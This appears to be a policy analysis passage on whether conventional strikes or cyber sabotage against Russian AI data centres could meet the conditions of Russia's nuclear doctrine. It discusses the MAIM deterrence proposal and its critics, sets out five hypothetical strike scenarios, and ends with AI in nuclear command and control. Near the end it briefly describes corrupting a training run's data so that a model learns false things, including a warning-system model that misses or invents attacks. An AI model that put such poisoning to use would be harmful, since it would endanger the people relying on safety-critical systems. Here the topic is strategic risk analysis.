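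The lack of a ban by name also does little to show that using nuclear weapons is lawful. No treaty bans rifles, but shooting prisoners is a war crime. The general rules against attacking civilians and causing indiscriminate harm apply to nuclear weapons as they do to other weapons, as the Court unanimously held. A treaty that does ban nuclear weapons by name took effect in January 2021, but it binds only the states that joined, and Russia did not. *Вступление в силу Договора о запрещении ядерного оружия 2017 г.* (Marusin, 2022), published earlier in Medvedev's journal, analyzes that treaty's legal effects.

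Even a generous reading of the gap would not cover all of Russia's current policy. The Court left open only cases where a state's survival is at stake, which is close to the test Russia abandoned in 2024. A "critical threat" to territorial integrity, a single ballistic missile or a massive drone raid can all fall well short of that. Losing every data centre in Russia would be a disaster for its economy, but it is hard to see how it would threaten the state's survival.

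According to Argumenty i Fakty, Medvedev also thinks that a nuclear power decides for itself which cases are exceptional, using its own idea of a proportionate response. He applies a stricter test to the United States when discussing Iran, pointing out that self-defence requires an armed attack and that the Court also requires necessity and proportionality. By that test, a Russian nuclear strike to stop a delivery of warheads to Ukraine would be unlawful, because a delivery is not an armed attack.

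The United States, Britain and France also told the Court that nuclear use in self-defence was not necessarily illegal, so Medvedev's broader view is not unusual. Unlike them, he treats a question the Court left open as one it decided in his favour.

The opinion also covered threats. The UN Charter prohibits both the threat and the use of force, according to a January 2026 Carnegie Endowment study, and the Court held that declaring a readiness to use force is unlawful if that use of force would be unlawful. This raises the question of whether Medvedev's warning to "the Kiev regime and its sponsors" was itself unlawful, which the published extracts do not address.

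### What other officials said in 2026

In July Peskov said that Russia could use nuclear weapons only if its existence were threatened, which is the 2020 standard and stricter than the decree. He may have been speaking loosely, or thinking of the 2014 military doctrine, which still contains that test. He has also called nuclear arms a "farewell weapon", according to the Belarusian broadcaster STV.

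In comments reported by the Vietnamese news site Soha, the Russian political scientist Yuri Baranchik objected that no official document defines such a threat or sets a criterion for it, such as the loss of 10 percent of Russia's territory or an enemy advance on Moscow. He thinks the danger could build up gradually, as outside pressure convinces the public and the elite that the state can no longer protect the country. On his account, a long series of strikes on everyday services might matter more than any single strike, because of its political effects rather than the value of the buildings.

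Peskov had sounded even less inclined to apply the policy in May, after a large overnight drone attack on Moscow and other regions. A state television reporter told him that Russians had more and more questions about such strikes. Peskov replied that nobody can threaten the existence of a nuclear power and that deterrence was the "cornerstone" of national security, according to Kravtsev on the Ukrainian site Comments.ua. If nobody can threaten a nuclear power's existence, Peskov's test for nuclear use is almost impossible to meet.

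Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov stayed closer to the 2024 text than Medvedev did. In the first half of the year he said that an attack on Russia's territorial integrity, even by states without nuclear weapons, "in the worst-case scenarios may lead to" nuclear use, according to Pravda.Ru. Like the decree's conventional-aggression clause, his statement refers to territory and covers non-nuclear attackers. It also keeps the decree's "may", which Medvedev replaced with an obligation.

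Putin spoke mainly about a war with the West. According to the Ukrainian site Irtafax, he said on 1 October that Moscow would consider every weapon it had if someone directly attacked Russian territory, including Kaliningrad. The state broadcaster Vesti reported a similar warning about direct aggression by the West's combined forces. Ukrainian drones had been hitting Russian territory for years, so Putin evidently did not count those strikes as direct attacks.

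Putin's other messages that autumn were calmer. On 19 November, at a summit in Shenzhen, he joined Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping in declaring that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg reported. Medvedev's article came out four days later. On 25 November, in a published interview, the American negotiator Jared Kushner said Putin had assured the United States he did not intend to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. That is a second-hand account of a private conversation, and no published document confirms it.

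### How much Medvedev's words count

Medvedev has no formal part in the president's decision and does not hold one of the three nuclear briefcases. An article also cannot amend a decree, as Fakti.bg noted. In September, Medvedev himself told Vedomosti that Russia had "every right" to respond to a critical threat to its sovereignty but that "the final decision will be made by the head of state", according to Yeni Şafak's *Medvedev says nuclear doctrine 'not a mere hint'*.

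Medvedev's own threshold also shifted during 2026. In January he suggested that a mass drone attack on Putin's residence could bring a strike with a "special" weapon, Mail.ru reported. Around the beginning of February he said Russia would use nuclear weapons only if its existence was in danger, and that it had not yet used them because it had faced no serious threat, according to the Bulgarian site Crimes.bg. By September his test was a critical threat to sovereignty, and by November it was a possible catastrophe. These positions differ too much for any one of them to be a reliable guide to Russian policy.

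The Institute for the Study of War thinks the Kremlin regularly uses Medvedev to spread nuclear threats to frighten Ukraine's partners into limiting Ukrainian strikes on Russia, according to 24tv.ua. The institute sees no sign that those strikes have made nuclear use more likely. The Bulgarian opinion site Pogled.info suggests that Medvedev chose a law journal because Western governments had stopped taking his social media posts seriously. This explanation is plausible but can't be proven.

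Medvedev is still more than a commentator, since he signed the secret deterrence paper of 2010 and is Putin's deputy on the body that controls the drafting of Russia's military doctrine. On 5 December Peskov responded to a Financial Times report, based on a former Kremlin official, about Russia's supposed intention to use nuclear weapons. He advised people to go by what serving Kremlin officials say, RIA Novosti reported. That rules out the newspaper's source but does not help when serving officials contradict one another. Peskov's words are probably the better guide to Putin's current thinking on what would justify nuclear use, because he is Putin's spokesman, while the decree remains the better guide to formal policy.

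Medvedev's article may matter more as a hint of how the policy may be worded in future. Putin and other officials claimed that the policy covered threats to territorial integrity well before the 2024 text included them. Medvedev has now claimed that it covers massive air attacks that could cause social catastrophe. If a future version of paragraph 19 included that phrase, an attack on large data centres would be much easier to fit under it than under the current version.

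## A strike on Russian AI compute by a nuclear power

Russian leaders could treat the drones that hit Yandex and Sber as part of a war already in its fifth year. It would be much harder for them to see American or Chinese missiles that way, because the missiles might be the start of a larger attack. Such a strike became a policy question in March 2025, when three American authors argued that nuclear powers would threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects, and that they should make those threats more orderly.

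### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that if one state made an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance", its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They think a country with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly every mental task, could overpower all the others. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

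MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence only loosely, because nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state would act before its rival had attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The clearest trigger they propose is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation builds the next. They fear that this could turn a short lead into one that no rival could close.

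A state could start by spying on a rival's AI project, then secretly damage a training run (the long computation that produces an AI model), launch open cyberattacks, and finally attack the data centre physically. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to clarify this escalation ladder in advance, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war. They also advise building large data centres in remote places. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, explains that sabotage there would kill fewer people and be less likely to escalate, and adds that the sites should be separate from critical military and civilian infrastructure.

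The lower steps have precedents. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which treats mutual threats of sabotage as a possible default outcome of AI rivalry, lists Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. But Nazi Germany and Iran had no nuclear weapons, and North Korea's arsenal was tiny compared with Russia's, so none of these cases shows how a major nuclear power would react to similar attacks.

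### Russia as attacker and as target

Most writing on MAIM is about the United States and China. When it mentions Russia, it is usually as a possible attacker. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects because it cannot otherwise compete in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Both claims are inferences from Russia's weakness, and neither source gives evidence of Russian planning.

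The same weakness makes Russia an unlikely target, because a rival has little reason to risk war over an AI project well behind its own.

If Russia stole an advanced AI model, even a modest Russian data centre might become worth attacking, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a current model is a set of files that a capable state could probably steal. Russia could also invite an attack by sabotaging an American data centre, since Washington might retaliate against a similar target, as Ukraine did after the strikes on Kyiv. In a general war between Russia and NATO, planners might target data centres for ordinary military reasons. Retaliation seems the most likely of these, given how many of the arguments have Russia striking first.

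### Would MAIM raise the risk of nuclear war?

Wildeford and Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, think MAIM lacks most of what makes nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear launch is a single, visible event, while AI progress is gradual and partly hidden, so nobody can say exactly when a rival has gone too far. They also point out that the threat of sabotage can itself be deterred. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so a country that hacked an American AI project could be risking nuclear war, and a missile strike would increase that risk. Attacking a Russian project would be at least as dangerous for the attacker.

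In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) worry that tighter security around AI projects could make deterrence more dangerous. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that at least matches the most competent humans in every kind of mental work. As it became more valuable, states would guard their projects more closely against hackers and infiltrators, and covert sabotage might stop working. Deterrence would then depend on threatening "ballistic attacks". One side might wrongly believe that its rival was training a powerful model in a particular data centre and fire missiles at the site, risking a nuclear exchange.

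This argument applies to Russia even more directly than the paper makes explicit, because if hacking fails, the attacker is left with the weapon that most plainly meets a published Russian threshold, condition 19(a).

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of this danger comes from the race for superintelligence. They argue that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would push states towards hasty attacks even if nobody had proposed MAIM, and that an agreed ladder with inspections would make those attacks less likely. They are probably right that a race without rules would also be dangerous, but that does not make the last step of the ladder any safer to take. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they cannot tell whether racing or deterrence carries the greater nuclear risk.

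Hendrycks and Khoja also defend vague red lines. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test that line. The same vagueness should worry anyone planning to sabotage a Russian data centre, because they would have to guess what Moscow counts as critical.

Delaney quantifies the dispute for the United States and China, but not for Russia. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the Americans developed superintelligence alone. If so, he thinks there is a 60 percent chance that China would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that Washington would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. These figures are personal judgments, and the chance of Washington backing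 down depends on how a government under attack weighs its AI programme against the risk of world war.

Other writers want to remove the reason to attack. Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also of RAND, draw on developments that steadied the Cold War rivalry and seek to make the American AI industry more resilient. An attacker gains little by destroying computers that a country can quickly replace. Russia, under sanctions, is far from being able to replace its computers that quickly.

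### Five hypothetical strikes

In each of the five invented cases below, a nuclear power attacks using only conventional weapons or hacking. The table shows whether each case meets the five conditions in paragraph 19.

| Strike | 19(a) Ballistic missile launch | 19(b) Weapons of mass destruction | 19(c) Critical sites | 19(d) Conventional aggression | 19(e) Massive air attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
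| Missiles on a commercial AI campus | Yes, if any missile is ballistic | No | No | Unlikely | Yes, if the launch is "massive" |
| Air raid on the supercomputers of a nuclear weapons laboratory | Only if the raid includes ballistic missiles | No | Doubtful | Unlikely | Yes, if the launch is "massive" |
| Attack on a military data centre that carries warning or command traffic | Yes, if any missile is ballistic | No | Yes, if the nuclear response would fail without it | Possible as part of a wider attack | Yes, if the launch is "massive" |
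| Attack on a data centre beside a nuclear power station | Yes, if any missile is ballistic | No | No | Possible if a reactor releases radiation | Yes, if the launch is "massive" |
| Covert cyber sabotage of a training run | No | No | No, unless it spreads to nuclear command | No | No |

The conditions in 19(a) and 19(e) depend on the weapon and hardly at all on the target. A ballistic missile heading for a bank's server hall or an empty field would still meet 19(a), and 19(e), the air-attack clause, does not mention targets either. A hypersonic glider, which a rocket carries up before it glides to its target, might fit both. It might fit 19(e) because the Russian Foreign Ministry text names hypersonic vehicles, and 19(a) because warning satellites would see the heat of the rocket launch.

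A nuclear power's missile strike on a commercial AI campus would hit the same kind of target as the October attack, but the weapon would matter more than the campus. Russia's General Staff would treat any incoming ballistic missile as nuclear, though its terminals would show roughly where the warheads were going to land. That could reassure officers if the campus stood alone in Siberia, but Russia's large data centres are not that isolated. Russia keeps missiles in silos at Kozelsk, in the same region as Yandex's Kaluga site, and at Tatishchevo, in the same region as Sber's site at Balakovo. A forecast impact in either region could look like the beginning of an attack on Russia's nuclear forces.

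An attacker could use cruise missiles and bombers instead. Ukraine's nightly drone raids suggest that Moscow counts only very large attacks as "massive", and a few stealth bombers might not qualify. But Russia's restraint toward Ukraine is weak evidence of how it would react to the same number of American aircraft, because a nuclear power's bombers and cruise missiles might carry nuclear warheads and Ukrainian drones cannot. Its restraint after the ATACMS strike on Bryansk is also weak evidence, because in that case a non-nuclear state fired short-range missiles at the edge of the country.

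**A raid on a weapons laboratory.** Nuclear weapons laboratories use supercomputers to simulate how warheads behave without exploding them. The machines would certainly belong to the state and would probably be "critically important". But losing them would not make the nuclear response fail, because the warheads already on Russian missiles would still work. The damage to warhead design and maintenance would appear over years.

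Russian officials might not accept that argument. Bombing the place where Russia designs its warheads would look like an attempt to disarm it, and officers would have to consider what the attacker might bomb next. The buildings could also contain nuclear material, and damaging it could cause the kind of disaster that paragraph 15(h) lists as a risk. If Russia ever ran a secret AI project at a weapons laboratory to keep spies out, an attacker following MAIM would be led to one of the most dangerous targets it could choose.

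**An attack on a military data centre.** If Russia relied on a single data centre, with no backup, to process warning signals or pass on launch orders, destroying it would meet 19(c), even if saboteurs did it with a truckload of explosives. If there were a backup, the attack probably would not meet 19(c), because Russia could still respond.

An attack by a nuclear power changes how the text of Russia's doctrine applies, as well as the mood in Moscow. Ukraine had no nuclear missiles to send through the gap it made in Russia's warning coverage at Armavir, but the United States would have. The loss of a single warning site therefore comes much closer to making Russia's nuclear response fail when the attacker is a nuclear power. The attacker might also not know everything the site does. A military data centre that processes drone footage could carry warning data on the same cables, and Russia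 would not want to reveal this.

Russia may build more data centres beside nuclear power stations. On 26 November 2026, at Sber's annual AI Journey conference, Putin called for large and small nuclear plants to support the development of AI, according to Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026). Building data centres next to power stations avoids long transmission lines. Nuclear stations also tend to be some distance from big cities, so a government could follow Hendrycks and colleagues' advice to build data centres in remote places and still put its AI chips next to a reactor. Delaney's version, which also keeps data centres away from critical infrastructure, would rule this out.

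A stray missile could hit the reactor building, but the attacker could also cause an accident without hitting it. A reactor that has shut down still needs electricity to cool its fuel, and a strike on a switchyard that served both sites could leave the station on its diesel generators. If those failed and the fuel released radiation, Russia could invoke 19(d), just as it could after a direct hit on the reactor. It might also call the result radiological warfare and invoke 19(b), but 19(b) requires the use of a weapon of mass destruction, and the attacker would have used a conventional weapon.

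A hacker could sabotage a training run by corrupting the data so that the model learned something false, or by introducing errors that ruined months of work. The attack would not use missiles, aircraft or other conventional weapons, so it could not meet 19(a), 19(d) or 19(e). That leaves only the critical-sites clause. A commercial training run has no part in the nuclear response, so the attack would not meet that clause either unless the malicious code reached a military network.

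Russia might not recognise the attack. Training runs fail for many ordinary reasons, and the developer might spend weeks looking for a bug. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM does not need attribution, because the risk of sabotage deters a project whoever is responsible. To make a nuclear threat, however, Russia would need to know whom to threaten. It could also cause a crisis by blaming a nuclear power for a training run that failed because of a software error.

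Delaney's list of possible attacks also includes some between hacking and missiles, such as hiring criminals to cut cables or blow up data centres, and assassinating leading researchers. The most extreme are small nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure and high-altitude nuclear explosions intended to cause an electromagnetic pulse. He is writing about a Chinese attack on the United States and considers these extremes much less likely than hacking. A nuclear strike on a Russian data centre would meet 19(b) outright. A high-altitude explosion could also disable Russia's command network, as Russian officials may have feared in 1995.

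On paper, then, an attacker could damage Russian AI compute without meeting a published condition by hacking it or hiring saboteurs. Russia could still retaliate with conventional weapons or its own sabotage, and the conflict could later reach the nuclear threshold by another route. Under paragraph 10 of the policy, an American attack would count as aggression by the whole of NATO, so allies that had no part in the decision could become targets.

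Paragraph 21 allows the president to tell other governments or international organisations that Russia is ready to use nuclear weapons, or has decided to. After a strike on a data centre, Putin could send such a notice and wait before using any. This would resemble the clarified escalation ladder that Hendrycks and colleagues want, except that the other side would learn about the step only after the attack. A warning from the attacker might also help, as Russia's notice to Washington before the Oreshnik launch did, but it would give the target time to move its people and possibly its chips.

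### Is AI compute part of Russia's sovereignty?

Russia's best argument for a nuclear response to the loss of its AI compute alone would be that the loss critically threatened its sovereignty. Its officials often describe AI as a matter of sovereignty. TASS's *IN BRIEF*, a summary of Putin's November speech, reports that he promised to keep developing "sovereign foundation models", large general-purpose models that companies adapt to many tasks. He said that training domestic models on reliable data was a question of "the sovereignty of our thinking and our values" as well as of technological independence. He warned that foreigners must not be able to press a "button" and make everything stop working.

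In November 2025 Alexander Vedyakhin, a senior executive at the bank Sber, described the countries with their own AI as a new "nuclear club", according to Modern Diplomacy's *Russia Says AI Will Create a New ‘Nuclear Club’ of Global Powers* (2025). He thought the state should use only domestic models in sensitive fields such as public services, health care and education.

These statements could support a legal argument that Russia's sovereignty depends on having its own models, that the models depend on computers inside Russia, and that an attack that destroyed the computers would therefore threaten sovereignty. The broad Russian usage of "sovereignty" that Grajewski describes makes this easier to argue.

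It is harder to argue that the threat to sovereignty would be "critical". In Putin's speech, sovereignty is mainly a goal of industrial policy, and a country can fall short of such a goal and still govern itself. He also described harm from foreign software and values, not from bombs. Losing Russian computers might push ministries and companies towards foreign models, which is the dependence he warned about, but this shift would be gradual and Moscow could try to limit it.

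Putin has also played down the importance of leading in AI. In 2017 he said that whoever led in the field would rule the world, but in November 2026 he said, according to TASS, that having even the latest generation of AI does not guarantee technological superiority. He added that the most expensive systems were probably not guaranteed to succeed commercially, and mentioned the risk to the banks financing them. If the most advanced AI does not guarantee superiority, it is hard to present the loss of older and smaller systems as a threat to the state. He may have been making the best of Russia's position, but Moscow would still have to explain the change.

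Russia also has little AI compute to lose. World Finance's *Russia's other AI war* describes Russia as lagging behind the leading powers, and Modern Diplomacy cites sanctions and limited computing power. Yandex's three ranked supercomputers have a combined speed of 50 petaflops. Nvidia rates its A100 chip at up to 19.5 teraflops (0.0195 petaflops) on the kind of calculation the ranking uses, so reaching that speed requires at least 2,600 chips. The real number is higher because no large machine reaches its rated speed, and Russia has other AI chips. But American companies have built single clusters of more than 100,000 newer chips.

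A small stock of compute is also easier to destroy completely. A few dozen missiles could not end American AI development, but they might remove most of Russia's capacity to train large models, and sanctions would slow the recovery. Losing nearly everything would be critical for Russia's AI industry, however little there was, and a Russian official could argue that this makes the attack critical. Whether the loss would be critical for the state depends on what the computers did for it, and the country's railways, ministries and armed forces ran without Yandex's supercomputers before 2020.

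This objection may weaken over time. Putin said that life without AI would soon be impossible, and Sputnik reports that he wants to bring it into every area of the economy and people's lives. He also proposed an independent framework for the whole digital economy, including data centres and modernised power grids. If tax collection, hospitals and payments come to depend on a few large data centres, destroying all of them at once could bring the government close to the kind of paralysis that the clause might cover, even if the Basic Principles stayed the same.

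The Basic Principles do not mention AI, computers or data centres. The president could change that at any time, and a reference to digital sovereignty in paragraph 19 would settle much of the argument over whether the policy covers strikes on AI compute. The drafters left it out in 2024, when Russian officials were already talking about sovereign AI.

### AI in Russia's nuclear command

A data centre would matter most to nuclear policy if Russia's warning and launch system could not work without it. Very little is publicly known about whether any data centre has that role. Perimeter is often called "Dead Hand" in the West, and the claim that its central component runs on AI is unconfirmed. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), warns that attacking a rival's military networks could blind it and set off an escalating "dead-hand" response. Even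 if Perimeter does not fire automatically, blinding Russia would be dangerous because frightened officers can act on bad information.

Academic work deals mostly with how AI might affect decisions. In *Waltzing into uncertainty*, Zatsepina (2026), a political scientist at Liverpool John Moores University, uses Russia as her case study. She argues that AI adds speed, opacity and bias to nuclear decisions and is likely to widen the gap between Russian and Western ideas of deterrence. A system trained on one side's assumptions could misread a limited strike by the other. That is a concern for a MAIM attack, which depends on the target understanding that the attacker wants only to stop an AI project. However, she discusses what AI could do and does not establish which systems Russia has installed.

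If Russia did install an AI model in its warning system, whether an attack on a data centre met the critical-sites clause would depend on where the model ran. Training a model takes a large data centre, but the finished model can often run on a few computers in a bunker. Destroying the data centre where it was trained would prevent updates but leave the installed copy working. The clause would apply if the warning system had to send data to the distant data centre and wait for an answer, and if officers could not go back to older methods in time.

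Military engineers have strong reasons not to link nuclear command systems to a commercial data centre. As Delaney points out, states can keep these systems completely separate from outside networks, which protects them against hacking. Dependence on AI could grow less visibly in supporting work, such as analysing satellite images or planning the movements of mobile missile launchers. Losing AI there would slow Russia's forces down, but the Russian wording requires more than a slowdown.

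Cyber sabotage of Russian AI could also damage a warning system by accident. Engineers might train the system's model on shared computers, and an attacker trying to slow a Russian AI project could tamper with that training run without knowing what the model was for. The model might then miss a real attack or report one that was not happening. A false report would make 19(a) relevant.

In September 1983, the Soviet warning system near Moscow reported five American missiles and gave the alert its highest level of confidence, according to the Irregular Warfare Center, an American defence institution. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as missiles in flight. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and reported a malfunction. An officer in his position today who relied on an AI system would need a way to check its answer against a radar or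 a colleague, and would have only a few minutes to do it.
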